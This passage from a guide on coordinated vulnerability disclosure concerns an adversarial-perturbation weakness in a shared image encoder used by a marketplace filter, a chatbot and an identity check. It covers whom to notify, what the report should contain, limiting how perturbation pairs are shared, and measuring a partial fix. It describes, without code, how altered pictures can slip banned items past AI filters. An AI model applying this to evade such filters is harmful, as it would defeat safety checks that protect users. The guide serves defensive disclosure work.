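| Identity check | Not tested | None | Let somebody open an account in another person's name |

Random noise of the same strength breaks 12 of the chatbot's 400 pictures. The difference between 12 and 18 could easily be chance, so the tester has no good evidence that this product shares the weakness. The tester can say that the identity check's public documentation names the same encoder, but not that the check is vulnerable.

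The marketplace already knows, because it ordered the test, and its contract may give it a say in who else receives the results. Once it agrees, the tester should write to the encoder's maintainer and the identity-check company on the same day. Only the maintainer can improve the shared encoder. The identity-check company faces the most serious potential harm and may be able to add human review within hours. The tester should ask CERT/CC to coordinate from the start, since it can contact the other vendors and check products the tester doesn't know about.

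The tester can warn everyone early and send the full details only to those who need them for a repair. If the tester tells only the maintainer and waits for a new encoder, the identity-check company can't protect its customers in the meantime because it doesn't know about the weakness. A brief warning also reveals much less than a working file. Limiting who gets the full details matters because each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. If five recipients each had an independent 3% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%.

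The private report to the maintainer should contain:

- one sentence on the harm, such as "a seller can hide a banned item from a filter built on this encoder"
- the encoder's exact version and a checksum of the file (a short code that changes if the file does), with the version of each product tested
- the preprocessing, the attack's settings, and the chatbot's prompts and scoring rule, in as much detail as in the test report
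- the counts and intervals in the table, the results with random noise, and how the tester chose the pictures
- five originals with their altered copies, all of which the tester has the right to share
- the conditions in which the attack failed
- the proposed publication date, the names of others who have received the report, and whether any of the details are already public
- possible repairs, clearly separated from those the tester has tried

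Some policies also require reporters to disclose any use of AI in preparing a report, as Piao and colleagues found.

Five pictures are enough to show the problem. Anyone who has both an original and its altered copy can work out the perturbation and could then add it to a picture of a knife, so the tester should send these pairs to the maintainer over an encrypted channel. Other vendors should get only altered pictures made from unpublished photographs. The tester can hold back the generator's code until the maintainer asks for it, and shouldn't share details about one vendor's customers or internal filters with another vendor.

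Suppose the maintainer replies within a week and releases version 2.2 on day 50. On 400 new pictures, the original perturbation succeeds 44 times, or 11%, with an interval from 8.3% to 14.4%. A new perturbation that the tester computes against version 2.2 succeeds 120 times, or 30%. The update has removed most of the first attack's effect but much less of the underlying weakness. The published account should include both figures and shouldn't call the flaw fixed.

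### If the owner won't fix it

The maintainer might instead answer on day 20 that misclassifying altered pictures is expected behaviour and outside its policy. The tester should first ask which part of the report led to that decision. If the maintainer saw no impact, a demonstration on a complete product, with the product owner's participation, may change the answer. If the maintainer couldn't reproduce the result, the two sides may be resizing images differently, which they can check in an afternoon.

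The refusal might also be reasonable, because a volunteer who published the encoder five years ago may not have the money or computers to retrain it. The maintainer could still add a warning to the encoder's documentation and list the affected versions, which takes almost no work and reaches companies the tester can't identify.

The product owners can act before the maintainer does. The marketplace can train its own copy on altered pictures, and the identity-check company can send doubtful cases to staff. Either company could also retrain the whole encoder. In the experiments described earlier, attacks made with public versions worked much less well after full retraining. This would mainly protect against people who don't have a copy of the retrained version.

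If the date passes without a repair, the tester should normally name the affected encoder version and publish the measured rates, the limits of the test and the steps product owners can take. The tester can keep the working perturbation private, because users don't need it to protect themselves. The tester shouldn't describe the identity-check product as vulnerable without a test. The tester can reasonably allow that product's company a further 30 days if it is partway through adding human review, it gives a completion date and nobody is already using the attack.

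Before accepting a bounty, a tester should read the programme's terms on publication, because some vendors may pay only if the finder stays silent until the vendor agrees to publication. A tester who wants the option to publish even if the vendor refuses should settle this before taking the money. Testers should never make their silence conditional on payment, because that could amount to extortion.
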